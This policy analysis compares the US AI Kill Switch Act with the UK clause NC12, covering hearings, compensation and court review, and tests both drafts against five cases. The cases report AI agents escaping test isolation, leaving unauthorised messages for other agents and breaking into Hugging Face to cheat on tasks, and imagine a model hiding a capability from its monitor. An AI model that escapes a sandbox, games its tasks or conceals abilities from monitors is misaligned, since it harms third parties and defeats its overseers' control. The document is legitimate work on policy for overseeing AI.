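The AI bill is similar enough to the mining Act that it would probably survive a general challenge to its lack of a prior hearing. But the mining Act's protections are stronger. Its grounds all concern present or approaching danger, while the AI bill's grounds include a covered incident, which may already be over, and loss of control, which is much vaguer than anything the Court approved in *Hodel*. The simplest way for Congress to strengthen the bill would be to copy the mining Act's rule on hearings, probably with a shorter period than 30 days.

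*Hodel* was also a challenge to the procedure as a whole. A company could accept that the statute was valid and still argue that the Secretary should have given it a hearing before issuing a particular order. Under the *Mathews* test, the company's interest would be large because the order would stop its main business. The risk of a mistake could also be high, since most confirmed alerts may be false alarms. Even a half-hour telephone call might correct some of those mistakes with little burden.

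Most cases would then depend on how urgent the threat was. If an AI agent were switching off power stations, even a half-hour delay would be too long, and a court would probably not require it. If the Secretary had known for two weeks that a model had hidden a capability from its monitor, it would be hard to justify ordering a shutdown without first calling the company. The bill treats both situations alike, so the Secretary could not tell from its text that the second order might be unconstitutional. Congress could require advance notice, as Australia does, unless the delay would defeat the order's purpose.

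### Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon

American judges have recently applied these principles to an AI company. Anthropic refused to let the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, ordered officials to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The department relied on two statutes with separate routes of appeal, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

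In California, Anthropic won on nearly all its claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated 27 August, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising its views on AI. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. Its main argument was that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that the company could not reach a model once the department had installed it, and stopped defending the argument.

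The judge also compared the government's words with its conduct. A few days before the designation, Hegseth had suggested using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating it as essential to national security. After the designation, his department kept negotiating for a contract.

Using the *Mathews* test, the judge found that Anthropic should have had a hearing first, because the company could have quickly cleared up the misunderstanding about its technology and the government had shown no urgency. The ruling's example of an urgent case is a suspected terrorist group that might move its money if officials warned it before freezing its accounts. A general appeal to national security did not justify denying Anthropic a prior hearing. Nor did the fact that the statute sometimes allowed officials to withhold information, because the government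 must follow the Constitution even when it complies with a statute.

Four weeks later, Anthropic lost by two votes to one in the other court, the D.C. Circuit. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found "ample support" for the view that using Claude was a security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into its models had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way abroad. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. On the hearing, it was enough that the department had promptly given Anthropic notice and reasons, and then a fair opportunity to contest them.

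The statutes explain some of the difference, since the statute at issue in the D.C. Circuit expressly lets an agency delay notice when an urgent security interest requires immediate action. But the judges also saw similar facts differently. The California judge saw no sign of malice in Claude's refusal of some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit majority treated refusals of this kind as evidence that the department could not be sure Claude would work when needed.

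On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those with no bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed the other way. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

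The D.C. Circuit would also hear challenges under Lieu's bill. If its ruling stands, a company there should expect the judges to accept a plausible security reason even when the supporting evidence is disputed. But a government choosing its own suppliers has a stronger claim to deference than one stopping a company from serving everybody else. *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (Tuli, 2026) argues that courts have to separate genuine security judgements from pretexts. A statute can make this easier by requiring the official to sign a statement of reasons before giving the order. A memorandum written afterwards, as in Anthropic's case, may give reasons that officials did not have when they acted.

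### Courts are slower than shutdowns

The timeline of the case is at least as worrying for a company as the result. The dates come mainly from the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days after Anthropic filed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic files in the D.C. Circuit | 9 March | 0 |
| It asks the court to suspend the designation | 11 March | 2 |
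| The court refuses, but speeds up the case | 8 April | 30 |
| The department reaffirms its decision | 3 June | 86 |
| The court rules | 25 September | 200 |

*Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the department's reconsideration came three months after the original decision. Five days under Lieu's bill would be a great improvement. But the court took four weeks to decide whether to suspend the designation. The export-control order of June lasted only 18 days, so at the same pace it would have ended before the judges ruled on suspending it.

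The California court moved faster, and Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The D.C. Circuit judges refused a suspension after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war. A company ordered to switch off a popular model could argue that its customers would suffer too, although the government would reply that the victims of the emergency would also suffer.

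Congress could require the court to decide within three days whether to suspend a shutdown order. It should also let the court rule on an order that has ended. American judges usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left to decide, but they make an exception for short-lived actions that the government may well repeat against the same party. A company might qualify for this exception, but an express rule would be safer. Without one, the seven-day expiry, which is meant to protect companies from indefinite orders, might let the government avoid ever having to defend an order in court.

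### Judicial review and secret evidence in Britain

If NC12's High Court route did not cover shutdown directions, a company could still apply for judicial review. The High Court can hear an urgent application within hours and suspend a minister's decision until it decides the case. The judge asks whether the minister had the legal power and acted fairly and rationally, but does not normally reconsider whether there was an emergency. If the decision was unlawful, the judge usually sends it back to the minister. NC12's wording would allow a more complete review because it lets the court vary requirements itself.

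British law also allows ministers to act without first consulting the people affected, for security reasons. In 1984 Margaret Thatcher's government banned trade unions at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, without consulting staff. The House of Lords held that fairness would ordinarily have required consultation, but that the government had reasonably feared consulting would provoke strikes and damage national security.

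*Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013) shows the limits of that argument. In 2009 the Treasury ordered British financial firms to stop dealing with an Iranian bank that it linked to Iran's nuclear programme. The law let the bank go to court afterwards, but the Supreme Court held by a majority that the Treasury should also have given it a chance to respond beforehand, because it was practical to do so. A majority also found the order arbitrary and disproportionate, since the Treasury had singled out one bank for a problem that other banks shared. An AI company could challenge a shutdown on the same ground if a minister shut down its model but not rival models with similar abilities.

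The bank waited nearly four years for that judgment. The court might also be unwilling to disagree with the minister on security questions. In Shamima Begum's citizenship case in 2021, the Supreme Court criticised lower judges for substituting their own view of national security for the Home Secretary's.

Secret evidence would make a challenge harder still. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a court can consider sensitive material that the company and its lawyers cannot see. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents the company's interests in the closed part of the hearing, but generally cannot discuss the case with the company after reading the material. This is a serious handicap in an AI dispute, because the advocate may not know whether a pattern in a log shows an escape or a routine backup, and cannot ask the engineers who would know.

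British judges have held that a terrorism suspect under tight restrictions must be told the essence of the case against them. They have not always required this when less is at stake, so a company could not count on it. American courts have given some businesses more protection. In *Ralls* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell wind farms near a naval site had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

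A shutdown statute could give the special advocate an independent technical expert with the same clearance. It could also guarantee the company a summary detailed enough to answer. The main provisions on review might then read:

> The Secretary of State must give the recipient written reasons, in enough detail for the recipient to respond, within 12 hours of giving a direction. The recipient may apply to the High Court, which must begin hearing the application within three days. The direction remains in force unless the court suspends it. The court may confirm, vary or cancel the direction, and may rule on it after it has expired.

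A hearing within three days would be demanding for everyone involved, but it would take place before a seven-day direction expired. The company could also put its case to the Judicial Commissioner, whose 72-hour deadline would fall at about the same time.

### Property rights under the European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply through the Human Rights Act 1998, gives people and companies a right to the "peaceful enjoyment" of their possessions. The government may interfere with this right in the public interest, but must strike a fair balance between the public's needs and the owner's.

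Courts distinguish between taking property and controlling its use. A state that takes property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value, but a state that only controls how property is used may not have to pay anything. A seven-day shutdown would almost certainly count as control, because the company would keep its computers and its model. Permanently deleting the model's weights would look much more like a taking.

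British judges testing the balance ask whether a less intrusive measure could have achieved the aim without unacceptably compromising it. This partly makes up for NC12's lack of such a requirement, but only for a company that goes to court.

The Convention protects income less strongly. The European Court of Human Rights generally treats future income as a possession only once a business has earned it or has an enforceable claim to it. A data centre's lost sales might therefore count for less than damage to its equipment or established goodwill.

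### Who pays for a mistaken order

Without a compensation clause, a company would probably bear the loss from a mistaken order in both Britain and the United States. British law gives no general right to damages for a minister's unlawful act, so the company would also have to prove something such as deliberate abuse of power, or a breach of human rights for which a court considered damages necessary. In the United States, Lieu's bill has no compensation clause. The Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property for public use, but judges have been reluctant to apply this to emergency measures, and federal law bars damages claims over many policy decisions.

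Two cases arising from the Second World War show how uncertain the general law can be. In each, an army destroyed oil company facilities so that advancing Japanese forces could not use them. The US Supreme Court decided in *Caltex* (1952) that the government need not pay for facilities in Manila. The House of Lords decided in *Burmah Oil* that the British government had to pay for installations in Burma, but Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which retrospectively cancelled the right to payment.

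Without compensation, one data centre could bear the cost of a shutdown that protects the whole country, which seems unfair, particularly if the danger came from a tenant or never existed. Having to pay compensation also gives officials a reason to choose the narrowest order that will work and to end it quickly. Companies may share alarming evidence sooner if a resulting shutdown would not ruin them financially.

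The objection to compensation is that a minister facing a large bill may wait too long to order a shutdown. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $960 million in seven days, so compensation for a single order could strain a department's budget. The department owes no compensation if the minister does nothing, even if the attack then costs the public far more. Paying from central government funds would reduce this imbalance, though the minister would still have to defend the expense. Capping compensation would also help, as would limiting it to direct costs, excluding lost profits.

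Paying everyone would also be wrong, because a company that carelessly released a dangerous model would benefit from its own fault. When British officials cull a flock because of bird flu, the government pays for healthy birds but not for those already infected, which rewards farmers for reporting an outbreak early. A shutdown law could similarly pay a company whose system turned out not to pose the danger that prompted the order, and a data centre operator or tenant that was not responsible for that danger. The independent reviewer's report on the order could supply the facts needed to decide these claims.

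A compensation rule would need to cover voluntary shutdowns. If only an official order led to payment, a company ready to switch off a suspicious model would have a reason to wait for one. For compensation purposes, the law could treat a written request from the minister as equivalent to an order.

NC12 settles none of this. It lets the High Court award compensation after an enforcement closure but does not specify whether the company must prove that the closure was unlawful or only that it lost money. The judges hearing the first claim would have to invent the principles, probably with hundreds of millions of pounds at stake.

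### What customers can claim

Customers who lose the service have even weaker claims. Many contracts for online services limit compensation to a credit against future bills and excuse the supplier when a government order prevents it from performing. A customer might recover fees it paid in advance but would rarely be compensated for lost business.

Suing the government for carelessness would be difficult too. In *Spartan Steel* (1972), contractors carelessly cut a cable and left an English factory without power for more than 14 hours. The Court of Appeal awarded its owner damages for the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the profit on that metal, but not for the other work the factory could have done during the outage. On that reasoning, a tenant whose servers broke in a badly managed shutdown might have a claim, but one that only lost a week's sales would not.

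Customers would also find it hard to challenge the order itself in the United States. Lieu's bill mentions only the covered entity as able to petition the Secretary or the D.C. Circuit. In *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), the Supreme Court held that consumers could not challenge federal milk price rules in court, because Congress had set up a review process for milk handlers and left consumers out. The government could argue the same about an AI company's users. In Britain, a hospital that depended on a data centre ordered to shut down would probably have enough of an interest to seek judicial review, though winning would not in itself bring it compensation.

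NC12's compensation power is just as narrow in practice. The court may order compensation without any stated limit on who receives it, but only the "operator or provider" has a right to apply, so a hospital would have to rely on the data centre to apply on its behalf.

If a law copied Australia's protection for companies that obey orders in good faith, customers would lose the defendant they could most easily sue. In exchange, it would be fair for a public fund to repay hospitals, councils and other essential services for the reasonable cost of coping with a shutdown, such as extra staff and temporary computing. Officials could check these costs against invoices and pay them without waiting for proof that the order was a mistake.

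## Testing the two drafts against five cases

A drafter can check a shutdown clause by applying its exact words to specific events. The first case below happened in July 2026, and the other four are invented. For NC12, we assume that ministers have made regulations that follow the clause. For the AI Kill Switch Act, we assume that Congress has passed it unchanged and that the cyber security agency CISA has not yet revised its definitions.

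### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents on isolated computers and, to measure their full ability, gave them fewer safeguards than customers' versions have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on very hard tasks got round the isolation, reached the internet and looked for the answers on other companies' systems. They first took control of an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained login details and a limited amount of private data.

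Nobody had told the agents to break in. They were trying to cheat in the test, but the break-in did not improve their scores. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use, accounted for less of it, and agents running on that model copied some private test data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible (Willison, 2026). The agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's internal network. A security alert there on 19 July led staff to begin stopping the tests. The next day, staff linked the activity to Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed its part. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model and restricted researchers'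 access to it.

The company had missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent leaving unauthorised messages for other agents and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Under the American bill, it is unclear whether the Secretary of Homeland Security could have given an order. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power, because a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". That reading is natural for whatever the agents did on OpenAI's own computers, because fixed tasks with automatic marking are clearly structured testing. It is less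 convincing for the break-in, because Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of a test.

The Secretary would have a better argument about the events of May, when OpenAI was training the internal model, because training does not clearly count as testing. The company could reply that this kind of training consists of setting a model tasks and marking the results, which is also how it tests models.

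Another doubt is whether the case meets the definition of a loss-of-control scenario, which requires the model to pursue a goal that its developer did not intend. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the tasks, so it could argue that only their methods were unintended. The Secretary could answer that some agents abandoned their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the whole group. The Secretary would probably win, but the bill's widest ground should cover its sponsors' main example more easily.

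The requirement that a system be available to others matters less, because OpenAI already qualifies through the models it sells. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas OpenAI had not released the main model, but an order could probably have covered that model too if its computing cost was above $100 million.

An order would probably have come too late to help Hugging Face. The Secretary would not have known which company to address until 20 July, and by then OpenAI was already stopping the tests. An early report could have helped more. If the alert of 27 June had started the bill's 15-day reporting period, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the break-in. The bill's co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, has a separate AI Incident Reporting Act with a seven-day limit, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for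 a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Under that limit, the report would have been due on 4 July, a week before the break-in. Both dates assume that OpenAI would have recognised the alert as a reportable incident, which its staff did not at the time.

Under **NC12**, the minister would almost certainly have had no power to act, because the theft of some private data from a software platform is not a "catastrophic risk". This would have been so even if the tests had run in a British data centre and British rules had covered Hugging Face's systems.

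If the damage had been much worse, the clause's availability requirement would have had a perverse result. The minister could have shut down GPT-5.6 Sol, because many people in Britain could use it, but not the internal model that was doing most of the harm. To stop that model, the minister would have had to close the whole data centre.

### Criminals using a model hosted abroad

In the second case, criminals outside Britain use an American company's model to break into a British power company. The model runs in Virginia and is popular in Britain. The criminals have bypassed the model's safeguards and reached the computers that control the electricity supply, but have not yet cut off anyone's power.

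This is the kind of attack NC12's supporters have in mind, but it is unclear whether the minister could give an order. The clause applies only to an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" and does not specify whether that includes a data centre in Virginia. British courts presume that an Act does not apply abroad unless Parliament has made clear that it does. The minister would have a stronger legal basis for ordering the company to cut off its British users, but that would not affect these criminals.

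The American Secretary could reach the company easily, and suspending one account would interrupt the attack. Nobody has died and the damage is below $100 million, so the order's lawfulness would depend on one of the bill's examples of loss of control, a model "behaving contrary to the instruction of such developer" where critical infrastructure is involved. Developers commonly instruct their models to refuse such requests, so a model that criminals have tricked into attacking a power company is arguably disobeying its developer. But a court might equally decide that a model doing what its user asks is not out of control. The Homeland Security Act defines critical infrastructure as systems vital to the United States, which would exclude a British power company, but the example also covers "another high-stakes context".

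Lieu's bill comes close to a better answer. It would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of "a violation of law", which includes hacking. But the Secretary could not order the suspension until a covered incident had occurred.

Other British proposals would not help much. Martin reports that Liz Lloyd, the cyber security minister, said the August powers over risky suppliers meant the government could "act before a threat materialises". Those powers would be useful if the power company were running the model itself, but here only the criminals are running it. For the same reason, reducing British firms' dependence on foreign technology, which Kelly presents as the other half of the problem, would not stop this attack.

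### An open-weight model on rented servers

In the third case, an attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs private copies on 60 servers, and the copies are disabling hospitals' computers. The servers belong to a dozen hosting companies, five of which are in Britain or the United States. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its July agents soon, so a real attack like this may not be far off.

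Neither draft allows a shutdown order. Under NC12, nobody has "made available" these copies to the public or to essential services, so there is legally no emergency. Under the American bill, the attacker is not a covered entity because he does not offer the model to a third party. The hosting companies are not covered either, because they rent out computers and do not operate the model.

Lieu acknowledged this gap to CNBC, saying that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, though they might later become "part of the alert system" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). His reason is that the developer cannot fix downloaded copies, but a hosting company can switch off a rented server without the developer's help.

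### A model that hides an ability

In the fourth case, millions of people use a model that has harmed none of them. Engineers then run an improved monitor over the records of ordinary use. They find that the model can write software for cyber attacks and has been hiding this ability from the old monitor.

The American bill allows an order, because "concealment of a capability" is a covered incident even if no one is harmed. But the testing exclusion would have applied if the engineers had seen the concealment only during an evaluation. The company might also deny that the model hid anything, and blame a poor monitor for failing to notice.

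A complete shutdown would be hard to justify as proportionate while nobody is in danger. The Secretary could order the company to disable the hidden ability, but engineers may struggle to confirm they have removed something the model has concealed once. Moving customers to an earlier version might be safer, unless that version has been doing the same thing.

NC12 gives the minister no power here, since there is no "security or operational compromise".

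### A compromised system beside hospital records

In the last case, a medium-sized software firm runs a scheduling agent for water companies and doctors' surgeries. The firm keeps its own machines in a shared data centre, where three hospitals also store their patient records. Intruders take over the agent and use it to attack the systems that manage the building's computers.

NC12 allows an order, because a successful attack could cause "large-scale disruption" to essential services. The minister could have the firm's machines switched off, which would probably end the attack and leave the records available. The minister could instead close the building, which would also stop the attack. But doctors would then lose access to the records, which is much of the harm the minister wants to prevent. NC12 does not require the minister to try the narrower order first.

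If the same thing happened in the United States, the Secretary probably could not order anybody to act, because the firm earns far less than $500 million a year and the landlord does not operate the agent. A lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* called the revenue threshold "very, very high" and expected few companies to reach it. She meant to reassure businesses that merely use AI, but the high threshold is less reassuring in an emergency, since intruders may find a small firm's system easier to take over than a large developer's.

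### The results

Where an order would be unlawful, the last column considers what it would achieve if the law allowed it.

| Case | Text | Lawful? | Deciding words | Recipient | Would it help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | NC12 | No | "catastrophic risk" | Nobody | No, because nobody knew the source in time |
| Hugging Face | US bill | Unclear | "other structured testing" | OpenAI | No, for the same reason |
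| Model hosted abroad | NC12 | Unclear | "used or deployed by a data centre" | The American developer, if anyone | No, if it only cuts off British users |
| Model hosted abroad | US bill | Unclear | "contrary to the instruction of such developer" | The developer | Yes, until the criminals find another account or model |
| Open-weight model | NC12 | No | "made available" | Nobody | Unclear, because foreign copies would keep running |
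| Open-weight model | US bill | No | "available to a third party" | Nobody | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Hidden ability | NC12 | No | "security or operational compromise" | Nobody | Yes, by giving investigators time |
| Hidden ability | US bill | Yes | "concealment of a capability" | The developer | Yes, by giving investigators time |
| Shared data centre | NC12 | Yes | "large-scale disruption" | The data centre operator | Yes, if it stops only the firm's machines |
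| Shared data centre | US bill | No | "not less than $500,000,000 in gross revenue" | Nobody | Yes, if it stops only the firm's machines |

Each text clearly allows an order in only one of the five cases, and not the same one. Five difficult examples are too few to measure how often either law would work, but they show that the texts have different gaps, because NC12 requires a damaged network and the American bill requires a large commercial company.

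### Changes of wording that would help

Congress could narrow the testing exclusion with one sentence:

> The exclusion for structured testing does not apply once a covered technology gains unauthorised access to a computer system belonging to anyone other than its developer or operator.

This would cover the break-in at Hugging Face and three incidents that Anthropic discovered when it reviewed its past tests. An outside supplier had mistakenly left Anthropic's models with internet access, and the models got into three companies' systems. One drawback is breadth, because a single login with somebody's leaked password would count. A worse one is that companies might stop looking for incidents for fear of an order. Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old records. Congress could reduce this risk by barring penalties for incidents that a company finds and reports itself.

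The definition of loss of control should also cover a model that pursues "an intended goal by means that its developer or operator has prohibited". On its own, this addition would be much too broad, because models often cheat at tasks in small ways, so it would need to be combined with the narrower definition proposed earlier. Even that definition might miss the July incident, since OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew about them. Changing "correcting or stopping" to "detecting, correcting or stopping" would fix this, but it would make the law somewhat less certain, because people would argue about how promptly a competent company should have noticed.

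CISA could not make these changes itself, because its power to revise definitions does not extend to incidents. Congress would have to vote on any change to how the bill defines them, although Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers.

For an attack like the one on the power company, the Secretary needs a small power that is available early:

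> The Secretary may order a covered entity to suspend an account for up to 72 hours on reasonable grounds to believe that a person is using it to attack critical infrastructure in any country.

A company could obey within minutes, and very few bystanders would suffer. But the power would apply to ordinary crime as well as catastrophes, and officials might come to use it routinely. NC12 could include a similar power and state that a direction may go to a company outside the United Kingdom. That would remove the doubt about Virginia, but a foreign company might then face a British order that conflicts with its own country's law.

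The open-weight case and the shared data centre require a different change to the American bill. Its revenue threshold makes sense for the duty to install and maintain shutdown controls, because those could be too expensive for a small firm, but much less sense for an emergency order, which may only require someone to switch off a machine. Congress could keep the threshold for the duty and allow emergency orders to be issued to "any person who controls a computer on which the AI system is running". NC12 could use the same words and drop its availability requirement for any system that is causing the emergency.

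This is the broadest of the changes, because an order could reach a university, a small hosting company or somebody's home. The trigger would therefore have to be stricter than the existing loss-of-control ground. Orders would also take longer to carry out, since a small company may have nobody on duty at night and no rehearsed procedure.

To deal with the hidden ability, NC12 could cover a situation where a compromise "is occurring or is likely to occur unless the Secretary of State acts". The minister might still lack grounds, because a hidden ability alone does not make an attack likely. That may be the right result for a full shutdown. A better addition for this case would be a milder power to make the developer restrict the model for 14 days while government testers examine it. The drawback is again breadth, because a company that had harmed nobody could lose part of its service over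 a disputed technical finding.

Finally, Sobel's clause should protect the hospitals:

> The Secretary of State may direct the shutdown of a data centre only if stopping the AI system alone would not prevent the harm, and only after considering the effect on everyone who relies on the data centre.

This would slow the decision, perhaps by hours if the operator does not know what its tenants store. Operators could keep an up-to-date list of tenants that support essential services, and ministers could consult it immediately. The list would be very useful to attackers, so operators would have to guard it well.

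### Obstacles that wording cannot remove

Even the broadest clause would not reliably stop the open-weight model. If all five British and American hosting companies obeyed at once, the other seven would still be running copies. The attacker could also rent replacement servers within minutes, while officials might need hours to trace each one. Orders could reduce the scale of the attack and give the hospitals some time, which may justify having the power. But the attacker would keep the model, and the hospitals would still need their own defences.

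Stopping the attack on the power company depends on a decision in Washington, which no British Act can control. In July Reuters reported that Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, had asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The concern was that foreign governments had become wary of depending on models that Washington could restrict. This does not suggest that the United States would refuse to help a British power company, and it might welcome a chance to use its control on an ally's behalf. But Britain would need an agreement that includes a contact who can be reached by telephone at night. It would also need an agreement with Beijing if the criminals used a model hosted in China.

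A shutdown order has to name the company it applies to, and in the Hugging Face case nobody knew where the attack came from. For several days, Hugging Face could see the intruder but could not identify the company behind it. OpenAI already had monitors that could flag this behaviour, but did not run them on these tests. A legislature could require companies to monitor agents during testing and training as well as after release, which would have helped Hugging Face in July more than any change to the emergency power.
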